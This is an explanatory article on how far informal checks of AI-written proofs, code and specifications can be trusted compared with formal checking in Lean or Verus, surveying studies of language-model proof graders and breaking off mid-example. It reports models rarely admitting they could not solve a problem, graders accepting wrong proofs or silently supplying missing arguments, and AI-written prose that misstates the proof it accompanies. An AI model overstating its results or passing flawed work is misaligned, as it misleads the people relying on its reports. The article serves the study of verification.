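# How much informal checks of AI-written proofs, code and specifications establish, compared with formal checking

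## What is being checked, and what counts as a check

Verification means finding out whether a proof proves its theorem or a program does its job. For most of history, people did this by reading. A referee goes through a paper line by line, a programmer goes through a colleague's code, and either may try a few cases. Since the late 1960s, people have also been able to write the argument in an artificial language with fixed rules and have a computer program test every step against those rules. AI systems now write proofs and programs for either kind of check, and whoever receives one has to decide which check to ask for and how much passing it establishes.

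### Claims, proofs, programs and specifications

"The result" can mean several different things, and much of the confusion about verification comes from failing to distinguish them. The *intended claim* is what somebody wants to know, for instance that the sum of two odd integers is even. People express such claims in ordinary language and leave much unsaid. A *formal statement* is a theorem written in the language of a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Somebody has to translate the intended claim into the formal statement, and may make mistakes in doing so.

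A *written proof* is an argument in prose and ordinary notation, like those published in journals. A *formal proof* is a derivation in the proof assistant's language. It proves the formal statement, even if that statement differs from what its author meant.

Software has a similar pair. A *program* is a set of instructions for a machine, and a *specification* states what the program must do. "Sort the list" is a specification in ordinary language. A formal one might state two logical conditions, that the output is in ascending order and that it contains exactly the items of the input. If the author forgets the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification.

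*Autoformalisation* is machine translation from ordinary language into a formal one. *Lean-GAP* (2026), which presents a collection of formalised algebra problems, uses the word for the translation of statements, while *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) uses it for the translation of mathematics in general, including proofs. The broader sense is more useful, and it extends naturally to technical text such as software requirements.

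### Informal verification

*Informal verification* means judging a proof, program or specification by reading it, reasoning about it in ordinary language or running tests, without a machine-checked derivation. Examples include an expert refereeing a paper, a reviewer reasoning through what code will do with an awkward input, and a language model marking a written proof. The model's verdict is informal even though a computer produces it, because it is a judgement about prose and nothing in the process forces it to follow the rules of logic.

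Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2025), in *Thinking Machines*, point out that a textbook proof draws on no fixed list of logical rules and leaves some of its axioms unstated. The reader has to understand each step and accept or reject it directly, which is hard to mechanise. In a formal proof, every symbol has an explicit definition or axioms behind it and every step applies a rule from a finite list, so a machine can decide whether the whole is a proof. They caution that "informal" should not suggest "inferior", since a prose proof can be both clear and rigorous, and they mention "prose proofs" as a better name. David Hilbert's axiomatic geometry is a borderline case because it states its axioms and definitions explicitly but argues from them in German prose. Its proofs are rigorous, but a reader's check of them is still informal verification.

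There is also a practical limit to what people can check by reading, and mathematicians reached it long before AI systems wrote proofs. Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on the proof but could not certify all of it, and Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

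Testing is another kind of informal verification. A tester runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. This is like noticing that 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16 and concluding that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. The conclusion is true, but the two sums establish only those two cases. A failed test can be decisive, though, because one counterexample refutes a general claim.

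### Formal checking and the Lean kernel

*Formal checking* means having a program confirm that every step of a derivation follows from stated axioms and definitions. *Lean*, a programming language in which people also write theorems and proofs, is the most important proof assistant for AI-written mathematics. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft Research in 2013 as a tool for proving software correct. Mathematicians later adopted it and built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

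Lean treats a theorem as a type, in the sense that "integer" and "text string" are types in programming, and a proof as a value of that type. Checking a proof then resembles the type checking an ordinary compiler does when it rejects a text string where a number belongs. Users seldom write out the full value, called a *proof term*. Instead, they give commands called tactics, each of which generates part of the term in a much smaller core language.

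The *kernel* is the small part of the proof assistant that finally accepts or rejects that term. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing your own checker, explains that the kernel works out the type of the proof term and tests whether it matches, by definition, the type that the user gave as the theorem. Lean's reference manual adds that the kernel only checks terms, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system. A faulty tactic may produce a bad term, but the kernel should reject it. Unless the kernel itself is faulty, the user does not need to trust the tactics or the person or AI system that chose them.

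### The sum of two odd integers

A small theorem illustrates the division of labour. The online textbook chapter *Parity and divisibility*, which teaches proof on paper and in Lean side by side, uses the usual definitions, in which an integer *a* is odd if *a* = 2*k* + 1 and even if *a* = 2*k*, for some integer *k*. The theorem's written proof takes three lines.

> Let *m* and *n* be odd integers. Then there are integers *j* and *k* with *m* = 2*j* + 1 and *n* = 2*k* + 1.
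> Adding, *m* + *n* = 2*j* + 2*k* + 2 = 2(*j* + *k* + 1).
> Since *j* + *k* + 1 is an integer, *m* + *n* is even.

A reader who checks this sees that the definitions are standard and that *m* and *n* stand for any odd integers. She notices that the proof uses two letters, *j* and *k*, which it must do because *m* and *n* may differ. She follows the algebra and, probably without noticing, supplies the rules for regrouping and reordering a sum, which the proof doesn't mention.

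In Lean the same theorem and the same argument can look like this:

```
theorem sum_of_two_odds (m n : ℤ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨j + k + 1, by rw [hj, hk]; ring⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. It introduces two integers (ℤ is the type of integers), assumes that each is odd, and asserts that their sum is even. The rest is the proof. The two `obtain` lines extract the numbers *j* and *k* that the assumptions provide. The last line gives *j* + *k* + 1 as the number whose double is *m* + *n*, substitutes for *m* and *n*, and uses the tactic `ring` to do the algebra.

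The kernel confirms that the resulting term is a proof of exactly this formal statement, given the definitions of `Odd`, `Even`, addition and ℤ in the files that the proof imports. It checks every step, including the regrouping of sums that the reader did by habit, which the term makes explicit. Somebody still has to read the definitions to check that `Odd` and `Even` mean what people mean by "odd" and "even". LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Algebra.Ring.Parity*, a browsable copy of the relevant library file, has the definition of `Odd` and a version of the theorem that uses the same number, *j* + *k* + 1, with different letters. `Even` is defined in a different file, where a number is even if it equals *r* + *r* for some *r*, which agrees with the textbook's 2*k*.

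The library's version is also more general, covering any semiring, which is roughly any number system with addition and multiplication, whether or not it has subtraction. This generality is convenient, but it can hide a mistake in a theorem's statement. If ℤ in the code above is changed to ℚ, the rational numbers, the kernel accepts the same proof. But every rational number *q* is "odd" under the library's definition, because *q* = 2 × (*q* − 1)/2 + 1, and every rational number is also "even", because it is the sum of its two halves. The altered theorem differs from the intended one by a single character, and it is true but not about parity.

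### Programs and their verifiers

Proof assistants can also check software. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that they let a programmer write a formal specification and then prove that the code always satisfies it, even in odd cases nobody thought to test. Other tools automate much of the proving. Dafny is a programming language with built-in specifications and a verifier that checks the code against them before the program runs. Its makers promise code that is provably correct "w.r.t. specifications", which doesn't cover errors in the specifications themselves. Verus does a similar job for Rust programs.

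The guide to Verus works through a function that multiplies an 8-bit integer (−128 to 127) by eight, using three additions that each double the result so far. A test with the input 10 correctly returns 80, but Verus does not verify the function, because an input of 100 would overflow at the first doubling. The programmer then adds a *precondition*, that the input lies between −16 and 15, and a *postcondition*, that the output equals eight times the input. Verus turns the code and these conditions into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver. If verification succeeds, the postcondition holds for every permitted input. Verus also rejects any call in the verified code that might break the precondition.

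If the programmer leaves out the postcondition, Verus will still verify the function, but this establishes only that the additions never overflow. A faulty version that multiplies by six would also pass.

Verus also differs from Lean in having no small kernel to check a finished proof term, so the user has to rely on the solver and on the translation into formulas. Both belong to the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for a formal result to hold. A Lean proof has a smaller trusted base, but if someone compiles and runs a Lean program, the trusted base also includes the compiler.

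### Three questions

A person deciding how far to trust a proof or program needs answers to three questions, and a check that settles one may leave the others unanswered.

1. Does the conclusion follow?
2. Is it the intended conclusion?
3. Is the written explanation itself right?

A proof assistant's kernel checks whether the conclusion follows. If the axioms, the definitions and the rest of the trusted base are sound, its result is as firm as any available. A careful reader of a written proof checks the same thing but sometimes gets it wrong, and a test checks it only for the inputs tried.

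Checking whether the conclusion is the intended one means comparing a formal text with something that exists only informally, in a sentence or in somebody's head, and no kernel can do that. Lean's manual separates "does the theorem have a valid proof" from "what does the theorem statement mean", and it treats every check it describes as useful only if the statement is the right one. Successful compilation establishes even less, because Lean will compile a statement with the placeholder `sorry` in place of a proof. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) requires both that a translated statement compile and that it express the same claim as the original. The second property is usually called *faithfulness*. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how a small omission can destroy it, using the textbook theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One plausible Lean version omits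 the condition that the set is nonempty. It compiles, but it is false, because an empty set has no point at which a function could attain a maximum.

Formal checking therefore cannot eliminate informal verification, but it can reduce the amount of reading. Someone who trusts the kernel can skip the proof, however long, but still has to read the formal statement and the definitions it depends on. For a verified program, they have to read the specification and any assumptions the verifier did not check.

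The question about the written explanation is easy to overlook. Suppose an AI system returns the Lean proof above with this paragraph: "Let *m* = 2*k* + 1 and *n* = 2*k* + 1. Then *m* + *n* = 4*k* + 2 = 2(2*k* + 1), which is even." The theorem is true and the kernel accepts the Lean file, but the paragraph is wrong as a proof because it uses *k* for both numbers and so covers only the case in which *m* and *n* are equal. The formal proof supports the prose only if the two make the same argument, a property that *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* calls proof faithfulness. The discrepancy matters to a mathematician who hopes to reuse the method or a programmer who will maintain the code relying on its comments, but not to someone who needs only the result.

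### Why the matter became pressing in 2025 and 2026

Until recently formal proofs were scarce because people had to write them. Kleppmann notes that the proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines, took 20 person-years. By September 2026 nobody needed to write Lean by hand any longer, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, which added that Anthropic's complete formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem a week earlier had drawn little attention. That November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, and released it as roughly 17 million lines of Lean. No human can read that much, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit behind Lean ran the code through the checker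 and declared "full confidence" in it. OpenAI had by then released hundreds of further results, which mathematicians were scrambling to assess, according to Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*. Prose proofs multiplied as well. The Leiden Declaration, which has hundreds of signatories and is summarised in The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*, warns that AI models produce plausible arguments that reviewers struggle to tell from correct proofs. The Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg observed that inaccurate drafts take little effort to produce. Twenty-five leading mathematicians complained in an open letter, quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, that companies often announce solutions too hastily for a proper write-up. In software, Kleppmann would rather have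 an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it, and he expects the hard part to become knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people care about.

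## Measuring a proof grader against human experts

A language model's verdict on a written proof is a judgement that can be wrong, so anyone who relies on it needs to know how often the model is right. Researchers measure this by comparing the model's verdicts with those of human experts. A *grader* is a person or model that reads a proof and gives a verdict or mark, and testing one takes four steps.

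Researchers first collect proofs, nowadays mostly AI-written, since those are what the grader will have to assess. Experts then label each proof right or wrong, or give it a mark, usually from 0 to 7 as at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Next the researchers decide what to give the grader besides the problem and the candidate proof. They can supply a *reference solution*, which is a proof known to be correct, and a *marking scheme*, which lists the points each part of the argument earns, or they can withhold both. Finally, they compare the grader's verdicts with the experts'.

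Checking final answers against an answer key takes far less work than grading proofs, but a correct answer can come with an incorrect proof. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) examined solutions in which OpenAI's model o3 had reached the correct final answer, and found that only 59.5% of them contained a correct proof. Models also rarely reported their own failures, with only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions stating that the model could not solve the problem.

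### What accuracy leaves out

Every verdict falls into one of four boxes. *FaithSieve* (2026) gives the counts for GPT-5.4 on 350 Olympiad proofs:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right proofs | 120 | 33 | 153 |
| Wrong proofs | 8 | 189 | 197 |

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the labels, here 309 out of 350, or 88.3%. The *true acceptance rate* is the share of correct proofs that the grader accepts, 120 out of 153, or 78.4%. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of incorrect proofs that it accepts, 8 out of 197, or 4.1%. Most of this grader's mistakes are rejections of correct proofs.

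Another grader could make the same number of mistakes on these proofs, 41, but make all of them by accepting wrong proofs. Its accuracy would still be 88.3%, but its false acceptance rate would be 21%, five times as high. Someone who plans to build on the accepted proofs would much prefer the first grader. Accuracy can also improve without any change in false acceptances. *FaithSieve*'s own system, which adds formal evidence to the model's reading, raised accuracy on these proofs to 93.7% entirely by rejecting fewer right proofs, and it still accepted eight wrong ones.

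Accuracy also depends on the share of proofs that are correct. If 95 proofs in 100 are correct, a grader that accepts everything is 95% accurate but has a false acceptance rate of 100%. If most proofs are wrong, a grader that rejects everything can also seem accurate. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) reports that such a grader would agree with the experts on 71.5% of a 200-proof sample.

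The same study shows that two grading rules with similar accuracy can differ considerably in how many failed proofs they accept. Grayzel had three inexpensive models grade the 1,000 proofs of IMO-GradingBench, a collection of solutions to Olympiad-style problems of which experts had passed 341. Accepting a proof when at least two of the three models accept it gives an accuracy of 86.3%, and requiring all three gives 87.9%. The published figures imply that the majority rule accepted about 107 of the 659 proofs that experts had failed, or 16%, while the unanimous rule accepted about 45, or 7%. The unanimous rule also accepted fewer of the proofs that experts had passed, 78% compared with 91% for the majority rule.

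Two common measures correct for a collection with many more right proofs than wrong ones, or the reverse. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the true acceptance rate and the share of wrong proofs rejected, so a grader that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for the agreement expected by chance and gives such a grader 0. Both measures combine the two kinds of mistake into one number, so neither replaces the two acceptance rates. Readers comparing papers should also check how each defines "false positive", which means a right proof rejected in *FaithSieve* and a wrong proof accepted in Grayzel's study.

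### Comparing marks

When experts give marks, a grader who gives 6 where the expert gave 7 is less wrong than one who gives 0. *Quadratic weighted kappa* reflects this by charging each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size:

> κ = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *O*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *E*ᵢⱼ), where *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)² / (*N* − 1)²

*O*ᵢⱼ is the number of proofs to which the expert gave *i* and the grader gave *j*. *E*ᵢⱼ is the number expected if both gave each mark as often as they actually did, but assigned the marks to proofs at random. *N* is the number of possible marks, which is eight on a scale from 0 to 7, so a one-mark disagreement has a weight of 1/49 and a seven-mark disagreement has a weight of 1. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

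Suppose an expert gives four proofs 0, 2, 3 and 5, and a grader gives them 2, 4, 5 and 7. Each mark is two too high, so the squared differences add up to 16. Assigning the grader's four marks to the proofs at random would give an average total of 42. The factor of 1/49 cancels, so kappa is 1 − 16/42, or 0.62. The grader's uniform generosity lowers kappa, but the ordinary correlation between the two sets of marks is still 1, because the grader ranks and spaces the proofs exactly as the expert does.

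### The Open Proof Corpus

Dekoninck and colleagues concluded from a set of human-graded proofs that models can judge proofs about as well as people. They had six models write 5,062 proofs for 1,010 competition problems, about 84% of them at high-school level and the rest from undergraduate contests. Thirteen judges, all former IMO contestants or finalists in their countries' selection, labelled the proofs right or wrong over four weeks. They followed written guidelines on how much a proof may omit, saw an official solution where one existed, and could abstain. Partway through, the organisers began showing them a list of possible flaws in each proof, which OpenAI's o4-mini had drawn up without giving a verdict. The judges' agreement with o4-mini's verdicts did not change significantly after that, which suggests that the lists had not swayed them.

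Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Models then graded 292 proofs without a reference solution. The table gives the accuracy of some of these models, both for a single verdict and for the majority of five verdicts.

| Grader | One verdict | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 90.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
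| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

Only 36% of the 292 proofs were correct, so a grader that rejected them all would have scored 64%, and GPT-4.1 scored lower than that. For the highest scores in the table, the margin of error on 292 proofs is about ±3.5 percentage points, and neither of GPT-5's scores is measurably different from the human score. The human score comes from the double-graded proofs across the whole corpus, which should resemble the 292 but are not the same proofs. All of these scores measure overall accuracy, not how many wrong proofs GPT-5 accepted.

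When the researchers also gave the graders the official solutions, GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0%, and the largest gain, for a small model, was 4.7 points. A capable model seems to gain little from seeing the official solution when it gives a yes-or-no verdict on a contest problem. Who wrote the proof matters more. In a comparison of four models, three graded their own proofs less accurately than the others' proofs, and o3's accuracy on its own was 76.9%, which is a reason not to use a model as the only grader of its own proofs.

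### Errors in the human labels

When two judges disagree about a proof, at least one of them is wrong, so 90.4% agreement means that some labels are wrong. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate the error rate by assuming that each judge errs independently with the same probability *p*. The judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*², which gives a *p* of about 5%.

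If that is correct, a perfect grader would match a single judge's labels only about 95% of the time, so a score of 95% against such labels could not show whether a grader was perfect. Under the same assumption, a grader that errs with probability *q* matches the labels with probability 0.95(1 − *q*) + 0.05*q*. GPT-5's score of 89.3% therefore implies that it erred on about 6% of the proofs, and its score of 90.8% implies just under 5%. By this estimate, GPT-5 was about as reliable as a single judge, who errs on 5% of proofs.

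The main weakness of the 5% estimate is its assumption that the judges' errors are independent. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and another careful reader would probably be prone to overlook the same error. When both judges miss it, they agree, and the estimate counts their agreement as evidence that they were right. Because the model is scored against the judges' labels, it gains points for accepting the same persuasive but wrong proofs and loses points for catching errors the judges missed. A model could therefore match the human judges even if both accept many of the same wrong proofs.

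Faulty labels also distort the false acceptance rate, and the effect grows with the share of right proofs. If 360 of 1,000 proofs are right and 5% are mislabelled at random, 626 proofs will be labelled "wrong", including 18 that are right. A perfect grader accepts those 18, so its false acceptance rate appears to be 3%. If 677 of the 1,000 are right, the same rate of mislabelling raises the apparent false acceptance rate to 10%.

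The unanimous rule disagreed with the experts on 121 of the 1,000 proofs. Grayzel had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, mark 40 of these without seeing either side's verdict. Its verdict matched the experts' in 22 cases and the cheap graders' in 18. GPT-5.5's marks don't settle which side was right, but the nearly even split suggests that many of the disputes were not plain blunders. They typically depended on one technical judgment, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

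Some of the disagreement comes from converting marks into pass-or-fail verdicts. Of the 45 failed proofs that the unanimous rule accepted, 32 had an expert mark of 4 or 5, meaning the experts found them substantially right but incomplete. The graders could choose only 0, 1, 6 or 7, and 6 counted as a pass. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same collection, but its main results count only a 7 as correct, so a proof marked 6 is correct in one study and incorrect in the other. Before relying on either set of error rates, a user has to decide whether a proof with a small gap is good enough.

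### Planted errors

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, avoided part of the labelling problem by making the errors themselves. They took the reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 United States of America Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), chose a target mark at random, and added errors to a solution so that it would earn that mark under the marking scheme. The resulting benchmark, *Trojan-Bench(H)*, contains 48 solutions with expert marks. Of the errors it lists, 35% are logical gaps and 23% are misapplied theorems. The rest are mostly conceptual errors, computational slips and incomplete justifications.

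The two expert annotators reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76 with each other. They gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and came within one mark on 85%. None of the 20 models the researchers tested agreed with the experts as closely. Even with the reference solution, the marking scheme and a majority vote over 16 attempts, every model stayed below a kappa of 0.70, a standard the researchers borrowed from automated scoring in education. Without the solution and the scheme, the best model reached 0.53.

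The information given to the grader changed the direction of its errors as well as their size. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on average more than one mark too generous when it had the reference solution and marking scheme, and roughly half a mark too harsh when it had neither. Some of the smaller models, such as GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did better without them. The researchers found that these models often failed to follow the reference solution and invented content instead.

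The models look much worse here than in the Open Proof Corpus. GPT-5 matched the judges in the corpus, but here it averaged a kappa of only 0.56 with every aid supplied. This is surely partly because giving partial credit is harder than saying yes or no. The marking scheme sets how many points to deduct for a gap, which would also explain why hiding the reference material did so much harm here, when supplying a solution made so little difference to GPT-5 in the corpus. However, 48 solutions to six problems are too few to estimate any of these kappas very precisely.

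Planted errors also differ from the errors models make on their own. A reference solution with a planted error still follows the standard route and is correct almost everywhere else, so a grader that has the original can compare the two. The researchers say they planted logical gaps most often because such gaps are easier to control and spot. A model's own mistake, however, may affect the whole proof. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which tests both the writing and the grading of advanced proofs, found that on difficult problems even a strong model can commit to a wrong reading of the problem, or a wrong strategy, before any real derivation begins. Planted errors show which flaws a grader can detect and whether it weighs them properly, but not what share of a particular AI system's wrong proofs it will accept, because that depends on the errors that system tends to make.

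The researchers also automated the planting of errors with a program called *TROJAN*, in which Claude Opus 4.6 damages a correct proof, criticises the result and revises it until the errors fit the target mark. When two experts marked 50 of these proofs, their marks agreed with the intended ones at a kappa of 0.78. Graders' kappas were about 0.07 higher on the automatic errors than on the human ones, so a test built entirely from automatic errors would slightly overstate how well a grader performs.

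### A bandit that chooses the mark

To improve the grading, Ospanov and colleagues built *MABGrader*. It is named after the *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts has to divide a limited number of pulls between trying them all and playing the best one. In MABGrader the machines are the eight possible marks, from 0 to 7. A model first writes a justification for each mark. The same model, now prompted as a judge, rates the fairness of one of these justified marks from 1 to 5, and the program converts the rating into a reward between 0 and 1.

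After the judge has rated each mark once, the program chooses the next mark to rate by finding the *g* with the highest value of

> (average reward of *g* so far) + *c* √(2 ln *t* / *N*₉)

where *t* is the number of the round, *N*₉ is how often the judge has already rated mark *g*, and *c* is a constant. The second term is large for marks with few ratings, so the program gives an unlucky mark another chance. As ratings accumulate, the average reward counts for more, and most of the remaining rounds go to the marks still in contention. The researchers ran 16 rounds.

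They report a gain of 26.4% in kappa over *ProofGrader*, an earlier grading method. That figure matches the average of the relative gains for four models when ProofGrader takes a majority over 16 attempts:

| Model | ProofGrader | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The method improved the weaker graders but made no difference to the best one, which remained below the experts' 0.76. Much of the gain seems to come from reducing overly generous marking. Kimi K2.5's average excess fell from 2.2 marks to 0.2, and Gemini's fell from 1.3 to 0.3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had initially marked slightly too harshly. MABGrader also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it cannot grade the first proof of a theorem.

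### Smaller graders and the wording of the prompt

Naik and colleagues asked in April 2026 whether grading proofs requires the largest models. They compared two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open models on three collections of Olympiad-level proofs, without giving any of them reference solutions or marking schemes. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a modest gap given the difference in size.

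However, the gap came mostly from the smaller models accepting wrong proofs more often. Their false acceptance rates were 13.3 points higher on average than those of the large models, while the mean difference in false rejection rates was 1.1 points. The smaller models were also less consistent. The researchers gave each model each proof three times and counted how often all three verdicts agreed, and the smaller models scored up to 25% lower.

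The researchers read the failures and found two recurring patterns. Sometimes the model repeated the faulty reasoning word for word and approved it. At other times it supplied a missing argument itself, then passed the proof as though the author had included that argument. One of their remedies makes use of the second pattern by having the model repair the proof and reject it if any repair was necessary.

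The prompt strongly affected accuracy, even for frontier models. One that demanded strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, because the model then rejected many correct proofs. The researchers used an automated search to find 12 prompts that together let GPT-OSS-120B, one of the small models, detect 137 of 140 known errors. With the strictest prompt alone, it detected only 108. Prompts tuned this way also caused up to 37.3% of correct proofs to be rejected, so the researchers ran a second search for a combination that would detect errors without rejecting so many correct proofs. The resulting method calls the model 12 times, using eight different prompts, and accepts a proof if the model approves it in at least eight calls. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one collection from 75.5% to 85.2%, and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%.

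Grayzel's later comparison, which did supply a reference solution, found no gap in accuracy between the best cheap graders and frontier models. On 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts' pass-or-fail decisions 87.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%. GPT-OSS-120B cost about a hundredth as much as Claude, but its 87.5% was the best of four runs, the lowest of which was 83%, and the sample was too small to rank the leaders. Rankings also changed from one set of proofs to another. Of the three cheap graders, Gemma-4-31B was the worst on IMO-GradingBench and the best on ProofBench, another set of competition proofs, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the best on the first and the worst on the second. Anyone choosing a grader from a published ranking should therefore first try it on a sample of their own proofs.

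A grader may also reject a wrong proof for the wrong reason. To guard against this, Naik and colleagues required the detected error to match one that another model, GPT-5 Mini, had annotated in advance using the correct proof. They inspected only 15 of those annotations themselves. *FaithSieve* was tested on whether it could name the first faulty step, and it named the wrong step in 43 of the 189 wrong Olympiad proofs it rejected. The verdict is still useful for discarding a proof, but an author who follows such a report will repair the wrong passage.

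### University proofs

Competition problems have short solutions that somebody already knows, and they use a limited set of methods. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test described here that uses more advanced material. It covers 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Five models wrote proofs, and 48 experts with at least PhD-level coursework spent more than 1,000 hours grading them. Each problem went to two experts where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Seven models then graded the same proofs using rubrics that experts had refined.

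The models were lenient. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest grader, accepted 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8%. Accuracy figures would have hidden much of this leniency. These rates, combined with the share of all proofs that each model passed, imply that GPT-5.2 Pro was about 82% accurate and Llama 4 Maverick about 74%, while a grader that accepted every proof would have been 67.7% accurate.

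Overall pass rates are similarly misleading. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, closer to the experts' figure than any other model. But it accepted 39.6% of the wrong proofs and rejected 12.3% of the right ones, and these errors largely cancelled out in the overall rate. Labelling errors cannot explain false acceptance rates this high. Even if 5% of the labels were wrong, a pessimistic assumption for proofs graded by two experts, a perfect grader would accept only about 10% of the proofs labelled wrong.

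The bias varied by subject. In combinatorics, where proofs often have to construct something new, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, Grok 4's scores were 0.15 too low, apparently because it penalised proofs for leaving out routine steps that specialists usually omit. Two of the lenient models also gave slightly higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, but GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

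Gonzalez and colleagues tried a stricter rubric, which penalised the use of advanced theorems without derivation, and it hardly changed GPT-5.2 Pro's agreement with the experts. This seems at odds with the large effect of prompts in the April study, but the rubric restricted what a proof may assume, while the prompts changed how the model worked through the proof. Differences in how the model works through a proof may also explain why other university tests give lower figures. In *FaithSieve*'s collection of 200 university proofs, GPT-5.4 accepted only 4 of 70 wrong ones but rejected 22 of 130 right ones. GPT-5.4 is a newer model and the proofs were different, but the task also required it to locate the first error, and a grader told to look for an error is likely to be stricter.

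On the advanced proofs of *AdvancedMathBench*, GPT-5.5 accepted 112 wrong proofs and rejected 95 right ones. A much smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, accepted 251 wrong proofs and rejected 17 right ones. The smaller model would look like the better grader if the only measure were the share of right proofs accepted. The same comparison found that a model's ability to avoid an error in its own proofs does not necessarily help it detect that error in proofs it didn't write, so a better prover may not be a better grader.

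### Research proofs and newer models

None of these collections consists of research proofs. The Open Proof Corpus excludes them by design, and Gonzalez and colleagues drew their problems from textbooks and examinations. This gap is hard to fill because a new theorem comes with no reference solution or marking scheme, and few people may be competent to label its proof. Ospanov and colleagues say their method does not cover refereeing new theorems, and Grayzel does not claim any transfer to grading without a reference. The results on easier material suggest that a grader will do worse on research proofs, though they don't show how much worse. Agreement fell when Ospanov and colleagues withheld the solution and scheme, and graders were most lenient where proofs had to construct something new.

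These studies also don't cover the models released since mid-2026, and comparable results for those models on expert-labelled proofs are hard to find. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 as graders, but apparently on whether AI agents' work met set criteria, which is a different task from following a proof. All three matched the reference labels on 96% or 97% of the criteria with the best procedure, but GPT-5.6 Sol matched them on 53% with the worst of the four procedures tried on it, mostly because it rejected work that deserved to pass. If proof grading is similar, an error rate measured for one of the new models will hold only for the prompt and procedure used to measure it.

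## How much one verdict should change your belief

The probability that an accepted proof is correct depends on how often the grader accepts correct proofs, how often it accepts incorrect ones, and how often the proof's source produces correct proofs.

### Turning acceptance rates into odds

Let the *base rate*, *b*, be the share of a source's proofs that are right before anybody checks them. Let *t* be the grader's true acceptance rate and *f* its false acceptance rate. Out of *N* proofs, *bN* are right, and the grader accepts *t* × *bN* of these. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are wrong, and it accepts *f* × (1 − *b*)*N* of them. Dividing the first number of acceptances by the second gives the odds that an accepted proof is right:

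> odds after a pass = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *t*/*f*

When a proof passes a check, the odds that it is right are multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, *t*/*f*, where *t* is the probability that a right proof passes and *f* is the probability that a wrong one does. If the ratio is 1, right and wrong proofs pass equally often, and a pass leaves the odds unchanged. A rejection multiplies the odds by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*) instead. The probability that the proof is right equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 3 give a probability of 3/4.

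### Seven passes among 48 wrong proofs

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to automate proof grading with GPT-5. The model judged 48 candidate proofs, 24 each for problems 5 and 6 of the 2025 USAMO, all written by the weaker open model GPT-OSS-120B. It accepted seven of them, although all 48 contained critical errors.

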